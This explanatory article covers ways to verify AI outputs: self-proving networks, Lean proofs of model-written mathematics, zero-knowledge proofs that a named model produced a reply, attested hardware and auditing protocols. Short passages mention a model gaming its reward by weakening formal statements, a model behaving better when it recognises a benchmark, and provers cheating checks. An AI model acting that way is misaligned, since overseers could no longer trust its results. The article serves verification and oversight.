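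The model's side of the bargain is weaker. Completeness requires that some honest prover can always convince the verifier of the right answer, but a trained network is only an approximation of that prover. Amit and colleagues therefore measure how often the network succeeds on inputs drawn from some distribution:

verifiability = probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a random input

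This is an average, so it can be high even if the model always fails on some kinds of input. If the verifier accepts a fraction β of the model's answers, it can accept a wrong answer on at most a fraction s of all inputs, so the model is right on at least β − s of inputs.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher than the soundness error, s. Suppose s is 1% and a poor model gives a correct, proved answer on only 1% of inputs. The verifier might also accept 1% of the wrong answers, which make up 99% of the total, so almost half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Three independent rounds of questioning solve this by reducing s to one in a million.

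When the prover is a trained network, each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. For example, a model that replies adequately in 99% of rounds gets through twenty rounds only about 82% of the time.

### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. One, Transcript Learning, uses conversations that the verifier accepted, each containing an input, the right answer, the verifier's questions and an honest prover's replies. The model is trained to produce the same answer and replies, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. On average, the training steps increase the probability that the model reproduces an accepted transcript exactly. The verifier accepts every exact copy, so this probability is a lower bound on verifiability.

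If an honest prover runs quickly, the trainer can use it to generate the transcripts. Otherwise, the trainer may be able to choose a solution first and build a problem around it. For example, the factors of p − 1 help to certify that a large number p is prime, but they are hard to find for a given p. It is much easier to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. However, a model trained on such problems may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

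Amit and colleagues also prove that Transcript Learning works if the training objective has a single, smooth peak, though they acknowledge that deep networks don't satisfy this condition. Their bound on the number of examples grows with the square of the proof's length.

The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no ready-made proofs. The model answers a question and tries to prove its answer to a copy of the verifier. If the verifier accepts, training makes the model more likely to produce the same output again; otherwise the model is left unchanged. A model that never finds an acceptable proof learns nothing this way, so Amit and colleagues start with Transcript Learning and then switch to this method.

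They tested both methods on greatest common divisors, where the witness is the pair of multipliers in the equation from the first section. They trained a small network of 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The verifier checks the equation and the two divisions as before, with a soundness error of zero. The last column of the table below is the difference between the two columns before it.

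| Training | Answer right | Answer right and proved | Right but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

All the models nearly always answered correctly, but they differed greatly in how often they could prove their answers. After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers. About 97% of those rejected answers were correct, so a rejection was very poor evidence that an answer was wrong.

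Verifier feedback helped, but the one run took a month and four days on a single graphics processor. The last method in the table did better in far less time (comparable runs took about 75 minutes). It has the model write out the first steps of Euclid's algorithm before the proof, and a trivial program removes these steps before the output reaches the verifier. The models could also prove answers that required more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than carry out the steps they were shown.

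Finding a greatest common divisor doesn't require a neural network, and each network in this experiment can prove only one kind of answer. The theory covers far more, since interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. However, the honest prover may take too long to produce the transcripts that a network would need to learn from.

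Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as an implementation of their second method. The two are similar, but much of that training rewards the model for matching a known answer or passing unit tests. Checking against a known answer doesn't help users who lack the answer, and wrong code can pass unit tests, as the audits of SWE-bench showed. Training on a checker's verdict gives users a witness only if the checker is sound and they can run it themselves.

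### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematics already has a general-purpose checker of this kind, called a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the one that AI companies use most. The author states a theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from a shared library, and then supplies a proof. Search programs can fill in many of the steps, but however clever or faulty they are, they have to produce a complete proof in which every step is explicit. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against the rules of logic, whether a human, a search program or a language model wrote it.

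Someone who receives a Lean proof from a stranger should check that the finished proof doesn't contain "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a gap. They should also have Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on, because a false axiom can prove anything. A cautious recipient also reruns the proof through an independently written kernel. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article on a software company's blog, goes through these checks for proofs that OpenAI published in August.

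A person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, and writes that no natural numbers a and b satisfy (a/b)² = 2. Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so 7/5 equals 1. The formal statement is therefore trivially true, because no whole number squared is 2. The kernel will correctly accept a short proof that has nothing to do with irrational numbers.

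Experts make mistakes like this too. In a 2022 discussion in the Lean community archive, a researcher counted about 40 fixes to the formal statements in the first version of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems written in formal language. Such an error can make a problem impossible or trivially easy. The risk grows when a model translates the statement as well as proving it, because giving a model credit for accepted proofs also rewards it for making the statement easier.

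Proof assistants can check programs in the same way. For example, a program can find the largest number in a list by going through it and remembering the largest number so far. A good specification requires that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. The proof relies on the fact that the remembered number is always in the list and at least as large as everything examined so far. The checker confirms that this holds after the first item, that each step preserves it, and that it implies the specification when the list runs out. The proof covers every list with at least one item, while a thousand unit tests would cover only a thousand lists.

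The specification can be wrong too. If it doesn't say that the result must be in the list, a program that always returns some enormous number may satisfy it. It may also leave out other things the user cares about. If it covers only the returned value, the program could send a copy of the list to somebody else, unless another rule forbids that. The user therefore has to read the specification as suspiciously as a mathematician reads a formal theorem, though the specification is usually much shorter than the code and proof together.

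AI systems are now good at finding formal proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, describes a large-scale test on open problems. Axiom Prover leads Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, with 264 solved. A plausible but invalid proof earns no points there, which removes one of the scoring problems found in coding benchmarks. But the leaderboard problems are theorems, so a high score doesn't show how often a model can write a useful program and prove it correct.

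### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has published mathematical results with varying amounts of checking during 2026. In February, it published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results, with every argument formalised in Lean by the model. The document is 249 pages long, but according to noze, a reader who relies on Lean has to read only twelve formal statements.

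The Lean proofs didn't end the arguments about August's results. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed that there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the ideas behind it are new or that it is valuable.

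On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The company supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more, but conceded that some of the proofs without Lean versions could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

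Anyone with a computer can check the formalised proofs in the release, and then needs only to read the statements and their definitions. The other proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, so a reader has to find an expert with the time to go through them. Major results can take months or years to review, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, which adds that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has reportedly not endorsed the findings. That panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. These details help people judge the model, but the validity of a Lean proof doesn't depend on them.

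A manuscript may lack a formalisation because nobody has attempted one yet, or because an attempt ran into a gap in the argument. A cautious reader will set unformalised manuscripts aside for now, and will probably discard many correct theorems by doing so.

The number of failed attempts matters only for some claims. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. This selection doesn't weaken a formalised proof, which is valid however many other attempts failed. It does matter for the unformalised manuscripts, because people who pick the most convincing of many arguments may also pick some convincing mistakes. It also matters for any claim about how good the model is. When the August results appeared, Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. The October release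 included statistics on attempts.

### Correct answers without a witness

Requiring a witness means rejecting some correct answers. In the divisor experiment, the loss ranged from 2.6% to 38.5% of all questions. A true theorem may have no proof that anyone can find, and a model may reach a right answer without being able to prove it. A system could also prove nearly all its answers to easy questions but almost none to hard ones, where users most need help.

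Machine learning researchers have long studied systems that answer some questions and decline others, which they call selective prediction. Zhang and colleagues contrast the guarantees of the usual methods with those of a sound verifier. The usual methods bound the error rate among the questions answered, averaged over new questions that resemble the labelled examples. A sound verifier bounds the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever the questions are like. The usual methods offer a weaker guarantee, but they work in any field where somebody can label examples.

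Formalising is also laborious, because somebody has to write the definitions, translate the statement and fill in steps that human readers would accept without comment. Models now do much of this, as OpenAI's August release showed, but a person still has to check that the translated statement matches the original. That can require reading a long chain of definitions in a new area of mathematics or for a large piece of software.

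Most questions people ask language models have no checker. This is often true even in programming, where some requirements may be written in ordinary language and others left unstated because everyone takes them for granted. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, explicitly assume that it is impractical to turn such a description into a formal specification, and train the verifier instead. A trained verifier covers more tasks, but nobody has proved that it rejects every wrong answer.

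Part of an answer may still be checkable. A tax adviser's model could attach a proof that its arithmetic is right and that it applied certain written rules. A person would still have to judge whether those rules fit the client's situation, and the user would have to remember which part the checker accepted.

### Grading the same answers with an answer key

A benchmark with an answer key is the obvious alternative. It takes few resources and gives credit for right answers that the model can't prove. It also works in fields without formal specifications, such as medical diagnosis, provided that experts agree on the answers to the test questions.

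Suppose a user has 10,000 new pairs of numbers like those in the divisor experiment. The network trained only on answers would get about 20 of them wrong, and the user wouldn't know which. The best self-proving network would leave about 400 without an accepted proof, but every accepted answer would be right, and the user could work out the 400 some other way. The first network is more useful if a wrong answer does little harm, since it answers everything and is right 99.8% of the time. The second is better if one undetected mistake could do serious harm.

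A black-box test score of 99.8% on one mix of questions does not guarantee the same accuracy on another, whereas a sound verifier rejects wrong answers on any mix. The system may prove a much smaller fraction of its answers on unfamiliar questions, possibly none, but the user will see the rejections. To predict how many answers the system will prove in practice, the owner still has to test it on realistic questions, as Amit and colleagues did when they measured verifiability on 1,000 new pairs.

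A tester can combine the methods by using an answer key to look for mistakes in the specification. If a verifier accepts an answer that experts know to be wrong, then either the verifier has a bug or the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Testing a few familiar cases can quickly reveal such problems. For example, if we replace 2 with 4 in the faulty statement about the square root of 2, we find the solution we expect (a = 2, b = 1). But if we use 9/4, whose square root is 3/2, Lean's rounding leaves no solution, which exposes the error.

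Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI turned to open research problems because its model's scores on existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated. Nobody knew the answers to those problems beforehand, so a tester had no answer key to grade the model against and could check a manuscript only by formalising it or finding an expert to read it.

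## Cryptographic proofs that a computation was done as claimed

Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model can't tell which model wrote the reply. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a provider can save money by serving a smaller model than it advertises. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal in which a vendor gives a model safety training that reduces its performance, publishes the model's safety scores, and then serves a version without that training.

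A cryptographic proof can settle whether a particular model produced a particular output. It needs no answer key, because the claim is only about how the output was computed. The claim is that y = F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x is the prompt, r is the random seed, y is the output and F is the exact procedure for running the model. A succinct proof of this claim is useful when the weights are secret or the verifier lacks the compute to rerun F.

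### Fixing the model

The owner starts by publishing a commitment to the weights. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning that the owner can't later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

A common way to commit to a model's weights uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. The owner cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string, the root, remains. Changing a single weight changes the root. To show that a block belongs to the model, the owner reveals it with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, which number only 30 for a billion blocks. A plain hash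 tree binds the owner to the weights but doesn't fully hide values that someone could guess, so owners of secret weights mix in random data.

### Turning the computation into equations

The prover then has to express F as equations about its intermediate values. Take one unit of a network with two inputs. It computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs y, which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula for z is already a polynomial equation. The cut-off at zero becomes an equation with two range conditions:

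y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0

The equation holds only if y is 0 or z, and the conditions mean that y must be the larger of the two. If z is 5, a prover who claims that y is 0 satisfies the equation but fails the last condition, because 0 − 5 is negative. Exponentials and other steps with no convenient polynomial form are replaced by look-ups in a fixed table.

The prover runs the model, records all the intermediate values, and commits to this record, called the trace. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion committed values for a prompt and reply of 16,384 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters.

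Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which keeps every value below p but makes larger results wrap around. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 equals 1. An equation can therefore hold modulo p even when its two sides are different whole numbers, and a prover could exploit this to change the computation and still pass. Solberg's prime is slightly below 2^31, and a single sum in a language model can already reach 2^29 or 2^30. Solberg therefore attaches bounds to every equation so that neither side can reach p.

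### Checking a billion equations quickly

To check all the equations at once, the verifier chooses a random weight for each, and the prover shows that the weighted sum of the errors (left side minus right side) is zero. If even one equation fails, the sum is almost certainly not zero. Many systems, including Sable, use a method from the early 1990s called sumcheck, which lets the verifier check this very long sum without adding it up.

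For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 7 add up to 13. Each can be labelled with two binary digits, with 00 for 1, 01 for 2, 10 for 3 and 11 for 7. The formula g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy gives the right number when x and y are the digits of its label, and it is also defined for other values of x and y.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 13 and sends g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is 7x + 3. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 13.
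2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which 7x + 3 is 38. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 16y + 11. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 11 and 27, and confirms that they add up to 38.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which 16y + 11 is 75. It works out g(5, 4) from the original formula and also gets 75.

A prover who claims that the sum is 14 can't send 7x + 3, which gives a sum of 13, so they have to send a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives a false value, which the prover then has to defend in the next step. The final comparison with g reveals the false claim. Sable chooses these random values from about 2^124 possibilities, so the prover has almost no chance of guessing them.

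For four numbers, this is more work than adding them up, but a billion numbers need only thirty rounds. The verifier doesn't have the trace, so in the last step the prover supplies the value of g at the chosen point, with evidence that it matches the commitment.

The prover can also do without a live verifier by hashing everything it has sent so far and using the result in place of the verifier's next random choice. Changing any message changes the choices that follow, so the prover can't tailor its messages to them. The finished proof is a certificate, a file that anyone can check later.

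A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Plain sumcheck isn't zero-knowledge, because it reveals some values of g, but a prover can mask these with random numbers. Sable has no masking, and Solberg estimates that its proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 of them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

### What soundness rests on

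The verifier in the divisor experiment was sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. But most succinct proofs are sound only if the prover can't break the underlying cryptography, so specialists call them arguments. Sable's security analysis treats its hash function as if it produced truly random output. On that assumption, Solberg puts the soundness error at 2^−103.

Some proof systems need a trusted setup. South and colleagues used one that relies on public parameters, which somebody has to generate from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. To guard against this, many people contribute randomness in turn, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. Systems based only on hash functions don't need a trusted setup.

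The software must also match the mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Its developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system. They wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but this is black-box testing of the C++ program and doesn't prove it correct.

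### Certificates for an agent's actions

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes similar proofs for the actions of AI agents, such as paying an invoice or booking a flight. The owner of the receiving system writes a policy in formal logic. A compiler turns the policy into a polynomial that equals zero if the action complies and is positive if it doesn't.

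| Logic | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| a equals b | (a − b)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |

Suppose a policy requires the payee to be account 3 or account 7. For payee n, the polynomial is (n − 3)²(n − 7)². Payee 7 passes because (7 − 3)²(7 − 7)² = 16 × 0 = 0, while payee 5 fails because (5 − 3)²(5 − 7)² = 4 × 4 = 16.

If the amount a must also equal the invoice total t, the compiler adds (a − t)². Paying 90 to account 7 for an invoice of 100 then gives 0 + 100, which fails. Squares are never negative, so an error of −10 in one condition can't cancel an error of +10 in another. But squares can still cancel modulo a prime (for example, 1² + 2² = 0 modulo 5), so a practical compiler must ensure that a violation can't wrap around to zero.

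The same logic can describe calculations with many steps. Gabbay's example is a table of powers in which each column contains a base, an exponent, the result and a pointer to the column for the previous step. The column for 2² = 4 points to the one for 2¹ = 2, which points to the one for 2⁰ = 1. A table containing only the first of these columns fails the check, even though its result is correct, because the column it points to is missing. As in the divisor experiment, the verifier rejects a correct result without a proof.

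Gabbay's certificate identifies the policy, the compiler version, the proposed action and the approved verification key, and includes a succinct proof. The receiving system checks the certificate before it carries out the action, without needing to inspect the agent or repeat its work. A certificate is useful when the policy depends on secret data or a long calculation. For example, an agent might need to prove that a payment keeps a department within its annual budget without revealing the department's other payments. A certificate would be pointless for the payee rule alone, since a bank can see which account is about to receive the money.

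A red team could try a thousand times to trick the agent into making a forbidden payment and count how often it succeeds. A certificate requirement stops every payment that breaks the formal policy, even if somebody has tricked the agent, but it doesn't show how often the agent will fail to pay a legitimate bill. It also doesn't show that the policy is wise, since a payment to account 7 still passes if a fraudster has taken over that account. Gabbay's paper proposes a system that hasn't been deployed, and a practical compiler and measurements of how much computation the proofs take are still to come.

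### Proving a benchmark score

South and colleagues built a working system for proving benchmark scores in 2024. The model's owner converts the model into a standard format, and the ezkl software turns it into constraints. This produces a large proving key, which the owner keeps, and a small verification key for everyone else. The owner then runs the model on a public dataset in the ordinary way and saves the inputs and outputs. For each example, the owner generates a proof that the model with a given hash turned that input into that output. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that the hash is the same in all of them, compare the outputs with the right answers, and calculate the score.

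Publishing all the outputs lets others look for problems that the owner didn't measure, such as a face-recognition model working worse for some groups of people. But a competitor could use the outputs to train a copycat model. The owner can instead hide the outputs and publish one further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the score follows from them. This takes more computation, and somebody has to check that the scoring code is right.

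The researchers proved single outputs from eight kinds of model. Three of them, including a linear regression, were tiny, and the other five were neural networks:

| Model | Parameters | Proving one output | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| LSTM (an older kind of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s |
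| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT (a small transformer) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters, which is why nanoGPT took much longer than the larger image generator. A language model also needs a proof for every token it produces. At 2,781 seconds per proof, a thousand multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine. The proving key alone took up 219 GB.

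Proving a model's results on many examples together can take less work than proving each result separately. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves the accuracy of a decision tree on 5,000 examples in 250 seconds. The system saves work by checking each branch of the tree only once, even though many examples pass through the same branches.

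### The cost for large language models

Proofs for language models have become much faster since then. GPT-2, a 2019 model, is a common test case. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proof in 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware. According to Solberg, zkGPT needs about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving time depends heavily on the set-up. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the smallest version of GPT-2 took about 104 seconds for 16 tokens, and reducing the weights from 16 to 8 bits cut that time by less than 2%.

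Researchers can now also prove that a model of a useful size computed its output as claimed. The figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, come from a comparison in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System and model | Proving | Proof size | Checking | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
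| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one core | Solberg |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | about 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 s on 24 threads | Help Net Security |

Sable and FlashProve each need only one graphics processor, but Sable also needs up to 175 GiB of ordinary memory and FlashProve about 290 GB. FlashProve's model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and this commitment covers about 16 million requests. It processes requests in batches of 24, so at 110 tokens per second a full batch of 1,024-token requests takes nearly four minutes.

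Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Earlier systems were much slower. According to Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), one called VerInf took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. Attestable, a company, claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but it has not published its code and, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, labels its figures alpha results.

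At these costs, an owner can afford to prove a benchmark score, but probably not every reply to a customer. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Proofs for a thousand questions of that length would cost $64 and take about 26 hours to generate on one processor. They would fill about 141 GB, and checking them would take a little over five hours on a single core.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

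A proof needs exact rules, so Sable and FlashProve replace the language model with a version that uses whole numbers. Their proofs therefore don't cover the computation that providers normally run, which uses floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations and on which other requests the machine is handling.

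The whole-number version can score nearly as well as the original and still produce different text. On the two Qwen3 models Solberg tested, it scored within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But for Qwen2.5-32B, it ranked the same next token highest as the original did at only 86.3% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text.

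These differences add up over a long reply. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If disagreements are independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times, even at the lower rate. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. So a provider can't serve the ordinary model and attach exact proofs from the whole-number version afterwards. It has to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check that gives less assurance about which model wrote the reply.

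The systems also differ in how much of a reply they cover. In its main benchmark, FlashProve proves only one token per request, though Ticong reports that checking every token was not measurably slower. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect whether the provider cut a reply short. Sable proves every token, the stopping rule, and sampling from a seed that depends on a number the customer supplies.

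*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, tries to prove ordinary floating-point computation directly by setting limits on the rounding in each operation. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the zero-knowledge argument for the fastest version is still open.

### Attested hardware and partial checks

Attested hardware avoids most of the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the provider loads the software and weights, the chip hashes them and signs the hash, and a customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The chip then runs the model at close to normal speed, with ordinary arithmetic and random sampling. Peng and colleagues rate the overhead as low, compared with moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs.

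In return, the customer has to trust the chip and its maker. A dishonest manufacturer, or anyone who extracts a key, can sign false statements. The signature also covers only what the chip measured. If the chip hashed the software but not the weights, the provider could swap the model without changing the signature. For a customer who trusts the chip's maker more than the provider, this may still be the best choice. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the same hardware as a way to protect both model weights and users' data.

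*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces the overhead by checking only part of the computation. The prover commits to the whole trace, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4 milliseconds, though the proof is about 3.4 MB. Checking a single path will probably expose a completely different model, because most of its calculations don't match the committed weights, but it can easily miss a change to a few units.

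*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves whole layers chosen at random, and tests this on models up to Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers. If the prover falsifies one of those 80 layers and the verifier checks eight, the chance of detection is only 10%. The random choice also has to come from outside the prover, because a prover that derives it by hashing its own messages can make trivial changes to them and try again until the sample misses the false layer. Retrying is useless against a full proof with an error of 2^−103, but with a 10% chance of detection, the first sample usually misses the false layer.

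### What a proved score leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced certain outputs on a certain dataset, and that the score follows from them. But the dataset may be bad. A proof of a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, would have been valid even though the benchmark's hidden tests rejected correct repairs. South and colleagues warn that an owner could train a model to do well on a benchmark and then honestly serve that model. It would pass every check but might be useless for anything else.

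The proof also doesn't show that the model had never seen the questions. If the owner publishes the commitment before an independent tester writes the questions, the owner can't have trained the committed weights on them. For an existing dataset, the owner would have to prove what the training data contained. Proofs of training exist, but Peng and colleagues list one that takes up to 882 seconds per sample for a network with only 10 million parameters. Even a complete proof might not reveal a paraphrase of a test question in the training data.

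The owner can also choose the test conditions. A benchmark run might include instructions that customers never get, so the proof should cover the whole prompt. If the model samples at random, the owner could run the benchmark with many seeds and prove only the best run, unless somebody else chooses the seed. These proofs don't address the statistical question of whether a score on one dataset predicts performance on other inputs.

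To show that customers get the tested model, the provider must prove each reply separately against the same commitment. South and colleagues suggest that the provider reply immediately and produce proofs later, either for every reply or only for those that customers challenge. If the provider can't predict the challenges and 300 randomly chosen replies all pass, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that under 1% of replies came from a substitute model and differ from what the committed model would have written. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as a reply and customers challenge one reply in a thousand, proofs add about 5% to the provider's computation.

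A proof generated after the answer was delivered shows only that the committed model gives this output for this input. If a smaller model had actually written the same text, the proof would still pass. Such a match is likely for one-word answers and very unlikely for long ones.

Even if customers get the same weights, a model that recognises the benchmark may behave better there than it does for them.

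### Rerunning the benchmark through an interface

An auditor could instead send the benchmark questions to the provider's ordinary interface and grade the replies. This takes about one-fiftieth of the computation and works today for any model customers can access. It also tests the whole product, including hidden instructions and filters that a proof about the weights may leave out. The auditor can write new questions and doesn't need the provider to build anything.

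Matching test scores are weak evidence that two models are the same. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its score on 1,000 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a cheaper substitute that answers 79% correctly would often get about the same score. A proof distinguishes two models even if their outputs differ by a single token. The provider might also recognise the auditor's account and give it a better model than everyone else gets. Other people have to trust the auditor's report, whereas anyone can check a proof, even years later and without access to the provider. Some models, such as those that employers use to screen job applications, have no public interface to test.

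The industry's interest is mostly in identifying models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants thought proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could use such a proof, for example, to confirm that the running model is the one third parties evaluated. Anthropic also lists this among FlashProve's possible uses, but Ticong found no announcement that the company would add it to its commercial services.

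An auditor could combine the methods by sending new questions through the ordinary interface, grading the replies, and demanding proofs for a random sample of them. The grades would measure how well the product answers questions its owner has never seen, and the proofs would tie those answers to a published commitment. Customers could also challenge the replies they receive against the same commitment.

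## Interactive proofs about a model's average behaviour

A succinct proof can establish a model's score on a fixed list of questions. But the claim "the model answers 80% of customers' questions correctly" covers every question customers might ask, which is too many to run. The evidence has to come from a random sample, and scoring a large sample is expensive if people have to judge the answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) presents protocols in which the model's owner does most of the scoring and an auditor checks enough of it to catch a lie.

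Theorists have studied interactive proofs of proximity since 2004. In these protocols the verifier reads only a small part of the data, so it is required to reject only claims that are far from the truth. Here the auditor is the verifier and the owner is the prover. With high probability, the auditor must accept a model with one rate (say, 80% accuracy) and reject a model with another (say, 76%). The difference between these rates is the tolerance gap, g. If the true rate lies between them, the auditor may accept or reject the model.

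### Claims as averages

Each claim needs a distribution of inputs and a scoring rule, which assigns 1 or 0 based on an input and the model's output. The owner claims that the average score over the distribution is a certain number. An output scores 1 if the answer is right when the claim is about accuracy, or if the output is harmful when the claim is about the rate of harmful outputs. A person may have to judge whether an output is harmful.

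An average rating also fits this form. If people rate answers from 0 to 5, the rule is to pick a threshold from 1 to 5 at random and check whether the rating reaches it. A rating of 3 reaches three of the five thresholds, so it counts as 0.6 on average. To measure robustness, the auditor draws pairs of inputs that differ slightly, and the rule is to check whether the model's answer changes. The result is only an average over such pairs, so even if it is low, some small differences may still change the answer.

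Showing group fairness requires several averages because it compares rates within groups. For example, a bank might want to show that its model approves loans at similar rates for groups A and B. Each group's approval rate is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and get a loan, divided by the share who belong to the group, so comparing two groups requires four averages.

| | Group A | Group B |
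|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants in the group | 50% | 10% |
| Share in the group who get a loan | 30% | 5% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 50% |
| Approval rate if each share may be off by one point | 57% to 63% | 36% to 67% |

The second row, like the first, is a share of all applicants. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for group A but makes the figure for group B almost useless. A claim about a small group therefore needs a much smaller tolerance and many more evaluations, unless the auditor can draw inputs from that group directly. Equalised odds, a stricter standard, compares the groups twice, once among applicants who would repay and once among those who wouldn't, and requires eight averages.

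### The spot-checking protocol

The simplest protocol that Couteau and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. The owner fixes the model, for example by publishing a commitment to its weights, and agrees with the auditor on the scoring rule and the input distribution.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of inputs and sends it to the owner.
3. The owner runs the model on the whole sample and reports the score for every input.
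4. The auditor checks that the reported average is close to the claim. It then picks a few inputs at random, evaluates them itself, and rejects if any score differs from the owner's report.

The owner must fix the model before learning the sample, because otherwise they could train the model on it. They must also report the model's results before learning which inputs the auditor will recheck, or they could report those honestly and lie about the rest.

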